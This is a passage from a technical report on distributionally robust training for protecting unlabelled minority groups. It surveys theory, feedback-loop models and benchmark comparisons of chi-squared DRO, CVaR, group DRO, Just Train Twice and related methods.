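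$$\nu(R_k)\ge 1-\frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\,b_k}{\alpha_{\min}\,b}.$$

The robust risk is an upper bound on $R_k$ when the radius is large enough. If the robust risk is low enough to satisfy this condition for every group in every round, all the shares stay above the floor, so the same radius still covers every group.

The condition is demanding. If the floor is 20% and the maximum retention is 90%, a group that supplies 25% of newcomers must keep at least 87.5% of its users. If retention is 1 minus the risk, no group's risk is below 0.1, and the robust risk must be at most 0.125. Robust training makes the robust risk as small as the model allows, but that may still be above 0.125. Hashimoto and colleagues say the condition is hard to verify in practice, and a developer would also need to know how users react to errors.

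### A simulation and a survey

Hashimoto and colleagues tested these ideas in two experiments. The first simulated two groups, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution and gaining 1,000 new users per round. A single straight line could classify both groups accurately, but the best line for either group alone classified only half of the other group correctly. The fraction of users who left each group equalled that group's error rate.

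At first, the two groups were equally large and equally well served. Under average-loss training, random fluctuations upset this balance, and in most runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept it at about 0.8. In a separate test of different group sizes, the robust classifier still classified 75% of the minority correctly when that group made up only 1% of the data. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can start without any initial unfairness, but its groups were designed to conflict, and its users followed the assumed retention rule exactly.

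In the second experiment, which involved people, Hashimoto and colleagues built systems that suggest the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group, and labelled the two groups of tweets African-American English and Standard-American English. They varied the share of African-American English in the training data from 10% to 90% in five steps and trained one average-loss model and one robust model at each step.

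Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each used one of the ten systems to copy ten tweets in one of the two dialects. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000 responses.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated user retention rather than observing it over time, because a live experiment would have been too expensive. They fitted curves to the survey answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for any mix of training data, then used those curves in their update rule. In the simulation, robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off. By the formula for constant retention, that increase in retention would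 double the number of minority users in the long run.

The survey answers are weak evidence about retention. Workers copied assigned tweets, so "minority" refers to the dialect of the tweets, not the workers' own speech. People who say yes to a hypothetical question also may not return to a product. And a lower worst-group loss does not explain why the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of what users wanted.

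### Other ways in which a model changes its data

Users can react to a model without leaving; loan applicants, for example, may change their behaviour to get a better score. Performative prediction, a framework Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers all such reactions by letting the data distribution depend on the model in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

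Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend this framework to robust training. They prove that if $\omega\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, repeated robust training converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most this ratio. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, and $\omega$ limits how much farther the worst-case distribution shifts. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the robust objective changes, and $\gamma$ is the objective's minimum curvature.

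They tested the method on synthetic data in which one group supplied 80% of the examples and people adjusted their features in response to the classifier. The ranges below cover three strengths of reaction, after 30 rounds of retraining:

| Training | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.3–89.8% | 54.0% | 83.4–83.8% |
| Robust | 68.7–73.8% | 66.0–67.0% | 68.4–72.5% |

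The minority gained 12 to 13 percentage points, while the majority lost 16 to 21. This is a large loss for a moderate gain, though the worst-off group did better and the two groups ended up nearly equal. The experiment kept the groups' shares fixed, so it does not test whether robust training keeps users from leaving.

Peet-Pare and colleagues leave open which losses and reactions satisfy their assumptions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, call the assumptions unrealistic. The mean-estimation example supports this criticism. The worst case gives extra weight to the group at $-1$ when the estimate is slightly above 0, and to the group at 1 when it is slightly below. A tiny change in the model therefore moves the worst-case distribution a long way, so no finite $\omega$ exists around the fair estimate.

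An algorithm that handles this jump badly can go back and forth forever. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with the same two groups, where each group's share depends on the last estimate. They report that repeated chi-squared training with $r=1/6$ alternates between estimates of 0.2 and $-0.2$. But their calculation fixes a worst-case distribution and then fits the model to it, instead of finding the model with the lowest robust risk. The model with the lowest robust risk is the fair estimate of 0, which makes the two groups equal in size and does not change when the developer retrains. The example therefore shows a problem with algorithms that alternate between the weights and the model, not with the robust objective itself. Still, Jin and colleagues are right that Hashimoto and colleagues did not prove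 convergence to a stable model.

One of their alternatives also needs no group labels. It adds a multiple $c$ of the mean squared loss to the mean loss, and completing the square connects it to the chi-squared dual:

$$E_P[\ell]+c\,E_P[\ell^2]=c\,E_P\Big[\Big(\ell+\frac{1}{2c}\Big)^2\Big]-\frac{1}{4c}.$$

For non-negative losses, training with this penalty gives the same model as the method of Hashimoto and colleagues with the threshold fixed at $-1/(2c)$. Every example keeps some weight, and the weights change smoothly with the losses. Jin and colleagues prove that repeated training converges if the data do not react too strongly to the model, but a larger $c$ makes this condition stricter. In their experiments, where the reactions were also simulated, the penalty reduced the difference in loss between groups.

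Other recent work combines robustness and performative prediction for purposes other than protecting minority groups. Jia and colleagues prove convergence for other sets of distributions, including Wasserstein balls, when a developer has only a rough idea of how decisions change the data. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) guards against a wrong model of people's reactions. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) deals with strategic manipulation and sampling error. In these papers, the worst case represents the developer's uncertainty about the data.

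## Does it improve results for minority groups in practice?

A bound on a group's loss does not show that the group does better than it would under average-loss training. To test this, researchers have to train a model with each objective on the same data and compare the results group by group. These results range from large improvements to clear declines in performance, and depend heavily on the choice of radius and other settings.

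### Typed digits, crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong created a minority of known size by replacing up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones. Their classifier had no information about which digits were typed. It was a linear model on 4,509 features from LeNet, an early image network already trained in the ordinary way on the same images, so robust training affected only the final layer. They tuned the limit on parameter size for average-loss training and used the same limit for the robust models.

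They compared several radii and give the fullest figures for $r=100$ (their $\rho=50$). These are the error rates on typed test digits:

| Typed share of training data | All digits, average loss | All digits, robust | Digit 9, average loss | Digit 9, robust | Digit 6, average loss | Digit 6, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% | 35.63% | 38.39% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% | 21.06% | 14.27% |
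| 0.17% | 11.05% | 9.48% | 19.00% | 10.83% | 19.69% | 12.80% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% | 7.97% | 7.97% |
| 1.67% | 5.07% | 3.82% | 9.35% | 4.13% | 6.59% | 5.91% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% | 1.77% | 0.39% |

A ball of radius 100 contains the distribution of any group with at least 1/101 of the data, so the group bound covers the typed digits only in the last three rows. Robust training reduced the overall error in the other rows too. It made the largest relative improvement at 10%, where it eliminated about 70% of the errors. The robust classifier had an error of 5.18% with 60 typed images per digit, while average-loss training needed 100 per digit to reach a similar error of 5.07%.

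The error on handwritten digits, the majority group, stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. The gains on typed digits were uneven. On the digit 3, which is easy to recognise, the error rose slightly when typed digits made up 0.1% or 0.17% of the data. When the training data had no typed digits, the robust classifier did better on typed 9s and worse on typed 6s. Duchi and Namkoong say that the effects are not always strong, and suspect this is because typed digits differ from the worst case that training prepares for.

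Duchi and Namkoong's second dataset describes communities by 122 attributes, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime. They trained linear models on 1,800 communities and tested them on 318, repeating this for 50 random splits. As the radius grew from 0.002 to 20, the median error rose slowly and the largest error fell. The largest errors were much smaller than those of lasso, ridge and elastic net, three standard methods that limit the size of the parameters. But they report no results for groups of communities. A model can reduce its largest errors without helping any particular minority, so this experiment provides little evidence about group risk.

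In their third experiment, a classifier learned to recognise 120 dog breeds from 100 training images of each. It combined 120 linear models, each of which separated one breed from all the others, so that breed made up less than 1% of the examples. An answer counted as correct if the right breed was among the five with the highest scores. Accuracy rose from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed and from 28% to 38% overall. On the breeds that average-loss training handled worst, accuracy improved as $r$ increased to 20 and then declined, although the group bound for a share of 1/120 requires $r=119$.

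The improvement in overall accuracy makes this result harder to interpret. A linear model with 12,000 features and 12,000 training images can easily overfit. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective helped partly by limiting overfitting, which would benefit both common and rare cases.

### Weights that follow patterns in the data

The chi-squared worst case sets each example's weight from its loss alone, so an isolated error can gain as much weight as an error that belongs to a cluster of similar ones. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) require the weights to follow patterns in the data. They expect members of a disadvantaged group to share features or outcomes, even when nobody has recorded the group.

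Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains two models in turn. The learner predicts the outcome. The adversary computes a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1 from an example's features and outcome, and its training pushes the scores up where the learner's loss is high. Each of the $n$ examples then has the weight

$$\lambda_i = 1+\frac{n f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

A linear adversary worked best in the experiments. It can raise the weight of a whole region of the data, such as people with low values of some feature and a positive outcome, but it cannot single out scattered examples.

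The formula also limits how uneven the weights can be. They average 2 and are never below 1, so when they are rescaled to average 1, as in the rest of this report, every example has a weight of at least 0.5. On the Adult income data, the weights before rescaling clustered around 1 and 4. If they took exactly those two values, their chi-squared divergence would be 0.5, far less than the 4 needed to guarantee protection for a group with a fifth of the data. Some of ARL's advantage over chi-squared training may therefore come from milder reweighting.

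Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with the fixed-threshold method of Hashimoto and colleagues on three datasets, using small neural networks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They tuned the threshold $\eta$ in two ways, once by the procedure in the original paper and once for the best overall AUC. No group labels entered the training or the tuning. The table shows the AUC of the group with the lowest value, averaged over ten runs:

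| Dataset | Average loss | Chi-squared, original tuning | Chi-squared, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Chi-squared training did much worse than average-loss training on two of the three datasets. On the third, Adult, it matched average-loss training for the worst group when tuned for overall AUC, and it raised the smallest group's AUC from 0.875 to 0.933. ARL did even better on Adult, but its gains on the law school data were small, and it lowered the worst group's AUC on COMPAS.

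On the law school data, the chi-squared objective had an overall AUC of 0.709, compared with 0.813 for average-loss training. This gap is odd because the objective turns into average-loss training as its threshold falls towards minus infinity, so a search for the threshold with the best overall AUC should do about as well. Either the search left out very low thresholds or training failed at them, so the comparison probably makes the objective look worse than it is.

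These datasets also leave little room for improvement through reweighting. Lahoti and colleagues tried weighting people in inverse proportion to the size of their group, which requires group labels. This raised the worst group's AUC by only 0.009 on Adult and 0.005 on COMPAS, and lowered it on the law school data. Weighting by group and outcome together gave similar results.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler way to find the examples that need more weight:

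1. Train a model on the average loss for a limited number of epochs, and list the training examples that it classifies wrongly.
2. Train a new model on the average loss, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times.

The early stop matters because a large network may eventually classify every training example correctly, which would leave the list empty. The number of epochs and the number of repeats both need tuning.

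The four datasets in their tests all contain a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, which consists of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words of negation are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups in the training data. Models that rely on these clues fail on the examples where the clue is wrong.

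Liu and colleagues used CVaR as their robust baseline, and tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Worst-group accuracy on the test data was as follows:

| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
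| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about 6 points over average-loss training. Most of that gain came from CelebA, where overall accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. Just Train Twice gained 16 points and came close to group DRO, which, unlike Just Train Twice, needs group labels for the training data. On CivilComments, however, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO.

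CVaR and Just Train Twice both give extra weight to examples with high losses, but on Waterbirds they selected different shares of the worst group. That group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training data. It made up 19% of the list that Just Train Twice drew from its first model, and the list contained nearly 90% of the group. The group's share of the examples to which CVaR gave weight varied between 1% and 10% during training, and at times CVaR gave weight to only a fifth of the group.

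To test whether this movement was what hurt CVaR, Liu and colleagues made their own method more like it by updating the list during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs to 77.1% with updates every 10, which is close to CVaR's result. But updating every 20 epochs did worse still, at 72.1%. In another test, they replaced each listed example with a random one from the same group, and accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The method therefore works by giving enough weight to the right groups, and it hardly matters which examples within those groups receive it. Both tests used only Waterbirds.

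### Fine-tuning a model for tables

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) tests the chi-squared ball more directly. It starts from TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN predicts the outcome for a new row from labelled rows that the user supplies with it. The fine-tuning changes only 8,320 of TabPFN's 53 million parameters. These control how strongly each labelled row influences a prediction.

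The five main datasets cover incomes, bank marketing calls, credit card defaults, online shopping sessions and taxi rides. Each has a yes-or-no outcome. The groups combine an attribute, such as sex, with the outcome, so high-earning women form one group and low-earning women another. Accuracy in the first group is the share of high-earning women whom the model correctly predicts to be high earners. The overall score is the lowest accuracy among the four groups for each attribute, averaged over attributes and datasets. A second set of tests uses census data on incomes in three US states, and some models are tested in a different state from the one they were trained on.

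The study tries the chi-squared objective at five settings of $\alpha$, which is meant to be the smallest group share. Its radius is $r=2(1/\alpha-1)^2$ in the convention used here, much larger than the $1/\alpha-1$ that the group bound needs. The table therefore includes the smallest group share that each ball really covers:

| Setting $\alpha$ | Radius $r$ | Smallest share covered | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, census data |
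|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 0 | 1 | 47.34% | 65.26% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 47.19% | 63.27% |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 37.75% | 59.40% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 0.03 | 37.21% | 59.55% |
| 0.1 | 162 | 0.006 | 37.14% | 60.08% |

Average-loss training did best on both datasets. At $\alpha=0.2$ the radius is 32, eight times what the bound requires, which could well explain a bad result. But at $\alpha=0.4$ the radius is 4.5, close to the 4 that a developer would choose to protect groups with a fifth of the data, and worst-group accuracy was still nearly 10 points lower than with average-loss training. The average accuracy across groups also fell, from 73.3% to 69.7%, so the groups with higher accuracy did not gain at the expense of the worst one.

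The small number of trainable parameters does not explain this either, because the study's own method trained the same 8,320 parameters and raised worst-group accuracy to 72.57% and the average across groups to 79.31%. This method uses no group labels. Within each outcome, it clusters the training rows by TabPFN's internal representation of them, then fine-tunes with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. With the true groups, worst-group accuracy was only slightly higher, at 73.66%.

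For small neural networks trained from scratch, the chi-squared objective came out ahead of average-loss training. GEORGE, an earlier method that also combines clustering with group DRO, did much better on most of the datasets:

| Dataset | Average loss | Chi-squared | Just Train Twice | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 45.29% | 50.09% | 49.93% | 60.18% |
| Bank calls | 42.03% | 40.04% | 37.77% | 73.32% |
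| Card defaults | 28.52% | 34.16% | 35.51% | 56.60% |
| Online shopping | 50.11% | 52.40% | 52.59% | 71.56% |
| Taxi rides | 57.37% | 62.43% | 60.01% | 52.82% |
| Average | 44.67% | 47.82% | 47.16% | 62.89% |

The chi-squared gain of about 3 points is modest compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points on most datasets. Average accuracy across groups also fell by 2 points. The comparison is not strict, because the results for average-loss training and GEORGE come from the study's own runs, while those for chi-squared training and Just Train Twice come from a 2025 paper by Tong and colleagues. On the census data, chi-squared training was slightly ahead within states and slightly behind across states. Just Train Twice had no advantage over chi-squared training on the five tabular datasets, so its large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA do not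 carry over to every kind of data.

Many of these accuracies are below the 50% that random guessing would achieve, because a model that predicts the more common outcome for most people misses many of those with the rarer one. A developer could raise these accuracies without retraining by lowering the probability threshold for predicting the rarer outcome. A gain on this measure can therefore reflect a better balance between the two outcomes as much as better predictions for a demographic group.

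### Choosing the settings without group labels

Robust training does without group labels only if the developer can also choose its settings without them. Liu and colleagues measured what happens otherwise by tuning each method twice, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on the test data changed a great deal:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
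|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Average-loss training with settings tuned for the worst group reached 72.6% and 47.2% on the same datasets, so it did better than either special method with the wrong tuning. The settings include the number of epochs, the strength of regularisation, and the radius or its equivalent. Tuning for average accuracy usually led to longer training with weaker regularisation.

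The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough to match the full validation set of nearly 20,000. Labelling a hundred or a thousand examples takes far less work than labelling a training set, but it requires the developer to know which groups to look for, which Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to avoid.

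The group bound gives a radius for any minimum group share, so in principle the radius can be set without validation. However, the tuned levels of CVaR suggest that this radius is often not the best in practice. The worst group made up about 1% of the training data in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The best level was close to that share in CelebA, at 0.0085, but it was 0.2 in Waterbirds and 0.5 in MultiNLI, which are too high for CVaR to give a guarantee for a group of 1%.

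Duchi and Namkoong's heuristic of splitting the validation data by outcome needs no group labels. In a simulated regression problem with a hidden minority of 10%, the heuristic chose a model that improved predictions for the minority and barely worsened average performance. In a second simulation, the minority of interest never appeared in the training data, and the chosen model balanced average and minority performance in a way that Duchi and Namkoong call somewhat conservative. They tested the heuristic only on simulated data. It can work only when the hidden groups differ in their outcomes, or when the settings that suit a split by outcome also happen to suit a split by hidden group. For a yes-or-no outcome, it amounts to little more than checking performance on each outcome separately.

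The 2026 study uses inferred groups for tuning as well as for training. It assigns the validation rows to the same clusters and keeps the version of the model with the highest accuracy in its worst cluster. Not having true labels lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 1 point on the five main datasets, but by 6 points within states and 9 points across states on the census data.

For Massachusetts, tuning and training on inferred groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% for the original TabPFN to 70.9%, whereas using the true groups raised it to 79.3%. The results can also depend on the number of clusters. On the five main datasets, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.6% with two clusters per outcome to 61.4% with eight. Selecting the number with a standard measure of cluster separation gave two every time, which was the best choice for those datasets. On the census data, results were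 similar with between two and eight clusters.

### Where the gains appear

The chi-squared objective has worked best with linear models on fixed features, when the minority's examples are among the hardest to fit. This was the case for the typed digits, the hardest dog breeds, and the rarer class in the earlier experiment on protein fragments. In all three, the model's errors were concentrated in the group of interest, so the extra weight on high losses went mostly to that group. The autocomplete study also reported a gain for users of the minority dialect.

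The results are weaker for neural networks. Small networks trained on tabular data gained about 3 points in worst-group accuracy in one comparison, but did worse on two of three datasets in another. Fine-tuning TabPFN with the chi-squared objective did not help at any radius. For large image and text networks, the evidence here concerns CVaR, which made a big difference on only one of four datasets, and only when group labels were used for tuning. Methods that first identify a likely group and then raise the weight of the whole group produced larger gains on these benchmarks, provided that the groups they found were close to the ones that mattered.

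## When does robust training return the same model as average training?

Even with a larger radius, robust training may return almost the same model as average-loss training in two situations. If the loss counts classification errors, the robust objective ranks models by their average error. If a large network fits every training example, almost no loss remains for the example weights to act on. Both situations help explain the weak results for neural networks, but they need different remedies.

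### Counting errors

Suppose that the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, known as the 0-1 loss, and that a classifier has the error rate $p$. The losses then have the mean $p$ and the variance $p(1-p)$, so the standard-deviation formula gives the robust error until the correctly classified examples lose all their weight:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = \begin{cases} p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)} & \text{if } p\le \frac{1}{1+r},\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

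The robust error depends on the classifier only through its error rate $p$, and it rises with $p$ until it reaches 1. If a second classifier has a higher error rate than the first, we can treat it as making all the first one's errors and some more, because only the distribution of the losses matters. When the first classifier's robust error is below 1, its worst-case distribution gives some weight to the examples it gets right. The extra errors therefore raise the expected loss under that distribution, so the second classifier's robust error is higher.

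Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for every $f$-divergence. Ranking classifiers by robust error is the same as ranking them by average error, except that the robust error cannot separate classifiers once it has reached 1. Two classifiers show what this means for a minority with a fifth of the data:

| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Robust error, $r=4$ |
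|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 0% | 45% | 9% | 66% |

B has the lower robust error, although it is wrong on nearly half of the minority. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who uses robust error on validation data to choose the strength of regularisation or the length of training likewise selects the settings with the lowest average error.

The bound on group risk still holds, but it is weak. For classifier A it guarantees that no group with a fifth of the data has an error rate above 0.7. The average error alone gives a better guarantee. Even if all of A's errors fell within one such group, its error rate would be $0.1/0.2=0.5$. CVaR at level 0.2 is exactly 0.5 here, so it gives the best possible bound, but it too depends only on the average error. The next table compares the bounds at other error rates:

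| Average error | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error, $r=4$ | 21% | 49% | 70% | 86% | 100% |
| Highest possible error for a fifth of the data | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

### Losses that a model can be trained on

The 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, so developers train classifiers on a surrogate such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. The robust risk then depends on both how many predictions are wrong and how confident the predictions are, and robust training can return a different model than average training. The two models may or may not make different decisions.

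Hu and colleagues prove that robust training need not change a classifier's decisions if the model can represent any function and has unlimited data. Consider a yes-or-no outcome, and suppose that "yes" is the likelier answer for some input but the robust classifier predicts "no". The loss is then higher when the true answer is "yes", so the worst case gives those examples at least as much weight as the "no" examples. "Yes" is therefore still the likelier answer under the worst-case distribution, and a classifier that minimises the loss there would predict it, which contradicts the assumption. The argument does not cover inputs that get no weight, but some robust solution makes the best decision there too.

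However, the model's confidence can change a great deal. If "yes" is right for 90% of people and the inputs reveal nothing more, the robust model's predicted probability of "yes" under the logistic loss is $0.9-0.3\sqrt r$, or 0.6 at $r=1$. As $r$ grows, this probability falls to one half, the coin toss that Martinez and colleagues warn about, but no lower, so the decision never becomes "no".

Hu and colleagues show that, for real models and finite data, a solution of robust training is also a stationary point of average training with a steeper loss. With the chi-squared ball, the steeper loss is $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, where $\eta$ is the threshold at the solution. Suppose $\ell$ is the logistic loss and $\eta$ is below $\log 2\approx0.69$, the loss when the model gives both classes equal probability. Then, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the steeper loss leads to the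 same decisions as minimising the original one. They conclude that robust training makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its decisions more robust.

With simple models, robust training can return a different model from average training. A linear classifier often cannot make the best decision for every input, so it has to accept more errors in one region to make fewer in another. The steeper loss in robust training changes that balance. This is how robust training could reduce the errors on typed digits so much in the experiment by Duchi and Namkoong.

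Hu and colleagues also used linear models, with less success. They trained on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5, and report that the chi-squared ball gave similar results. Robust training had a higher average test error than average-loss training on all eight datasets. Under the worst reweighting of whole classes, its error was lower on only two. On the Adult income data, both methods had an error of 30.4% by this second measure.

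### Networks that fit every training example

The second mechanism does not depend on the type of loss. Setting the threshold in the dual form to 0 shows that, for non-negative losses,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta;r)\le\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{E_P[\ell^2]}.$$

If a network's training losses all approach zero, its robust risk also approaches zero at any radius, so the same network minimises both the average loss and the robust risk. In the penalised form, the weights approach 1 because the differences between losses become small compared with $\lambda$. In the constrained form, the weights can stay uneven, but the gradients they multiply approach zero.

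The minority can still do badly on new data. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with group DRO, which has the advantage of true group labels. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. Under standard settings, both training methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on test data was as follows:

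| Setting | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, average loss | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | | |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. It made a large difference once regularisation kept the networks from fitting every training example. This required a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength, and for BERT a stronger penalty did not help. With average-loss training, the same regularisation harmed the worst group, because a model that cannot fit every example fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty,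 average-loss training reached only 35.7% worst-group accuracy, even on the training data.

The table overstates the benefit of group DRO because its settings suit only that method. When Liu and colleagues tuned average-loss training for worst-group accuracy, it reached 72.6% on Waterbirds, still well below group DRO's 86.0%.

### Why the weights stop mattering

A large network can fit the same data in many ways, so several different models can reach zero training loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why reweighting often doesn't change which of them training returns. The analysis covers any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, including group DRO, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, even if the weights change from step to step.

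The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than training examples, and linearly independent inputs. The gradient for an example is a multiple of its input vector $x_i$, so every step adds a linear combination of the inputs to the parameters. Exactly one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the data. If the training loss goes to zero, training must converge to those parameters, however the examples were weighted.

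For example, if the inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and the targets are 1 and 2, any parameters of the form $(1,a,2-a)$ fit both examples. When training starts from zero, each step changes the second and third parameters by the same amount, so training can only end at $(1,1,1)$. A higher weight on either example changes how fast the model fits it, but not where training ends.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result in three directions:

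- Very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss behave almost like linear models, and the gap between the weighted and unweighted network shrinks to zero as the width grows.
- With the logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, which does not depend on the weights.
- A small penalty on parameter size does not help. If the training loss of a wide network stays below $\varepsilon$ under squared loss, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised average-loss training by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

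The proof that the training loss reaches zero relies on the assumption that each example's weight converges to a positive value. Training with a chi-squared ball may violate this assumption, because some examples can keep getting zero weight. For linear models with squared loss, this affects only whether the loss is guaranteed to reach zero. If it does reach zero, the final model is the same as the one from average training.

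They checked the theory with a small experiment, training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Adding a weak penalty did not change this. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the three solutions differed, but none of them fitted the training data perfectly any more.

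Practical networks have finite width and finite training time. The 17-point gain from group DRO on Waterbirds under standard settings shows that the weights can matter even when a network classifies every training image correctly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but cite broader benchmarks on which robust methods barely improved on average-loss training, even with early stopping. Since the end point of training depends on the examples and the starting parameters, they suggest more data or better pretraining. They also suggest changing the loss, for instance to give small groups larger margins.

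### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a network pretrained on broad data for others to adapt. Adaptation often changes only a small part of the network, which leaves less room to fit every example. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by keeping most of the network fixed and training only a linear classifier on its features. The method removes class information from those features before inferring groups, then adjusts the margins for the groups' sizes. The paper reports higher worst-group accuracy than average-loss training of the same kind of classifier, with consistent gains when the method adapts the model through prompts or small added layers instead.

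*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) offers a more direct test, because it varies how much of TabPFN can change during training. It gives the model 70% of the labelled rows as context and computes the training loss on the other 30%, so the model cannot look up the answers. In all five versions, including one that trained every parameter, worst-group accuracy was 20.5 to 25.2 points higher with group DRO on inferred groups than with average-loss training. Part of the gain may come from model selection, since only robust training used the inferred groups to choose when to stop.

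Training all the parameters was less reliable, with an average standard deviation between runs of 3.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the smallest version. Even then, the robust objective did not reduce to average-loss training. The chi-squared ball's failure on the same model therefore cannot be explained by the network having fitted all the training data. The more likely cause is the set of reweightings the ball allows, since group DRO succeeded by moving weight between whole clusters.

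### Giving whole groups the same weight

Hu and colleagues attribute the result for the 0-1 loss to the fact that the worst case can weight every example separately. They therefore require equal weights within each group that the developer specifies. At $r=4$, classifier A then has a robust error of 10% and classifier B 45%, so the ranking reverses. On the Adult data, with the classes as groups, training this way cut the error under the worst class reweighting from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The method needs group labels for training and protects only the groups that the developer specified.

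Clustering can replace the group labels if the clusters match the groups that matter. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports a simulation in which training TabPFN with group weights made its predictions depend more on labelled rows from the same group. For a typical row from a group with 5% of the data, those rows' share of the influence on the prediction rose from 23% to 56%. The same approach also improved worst-group accuracy for four other tabular models, by 15 to 22 points on average over the five main datasets.

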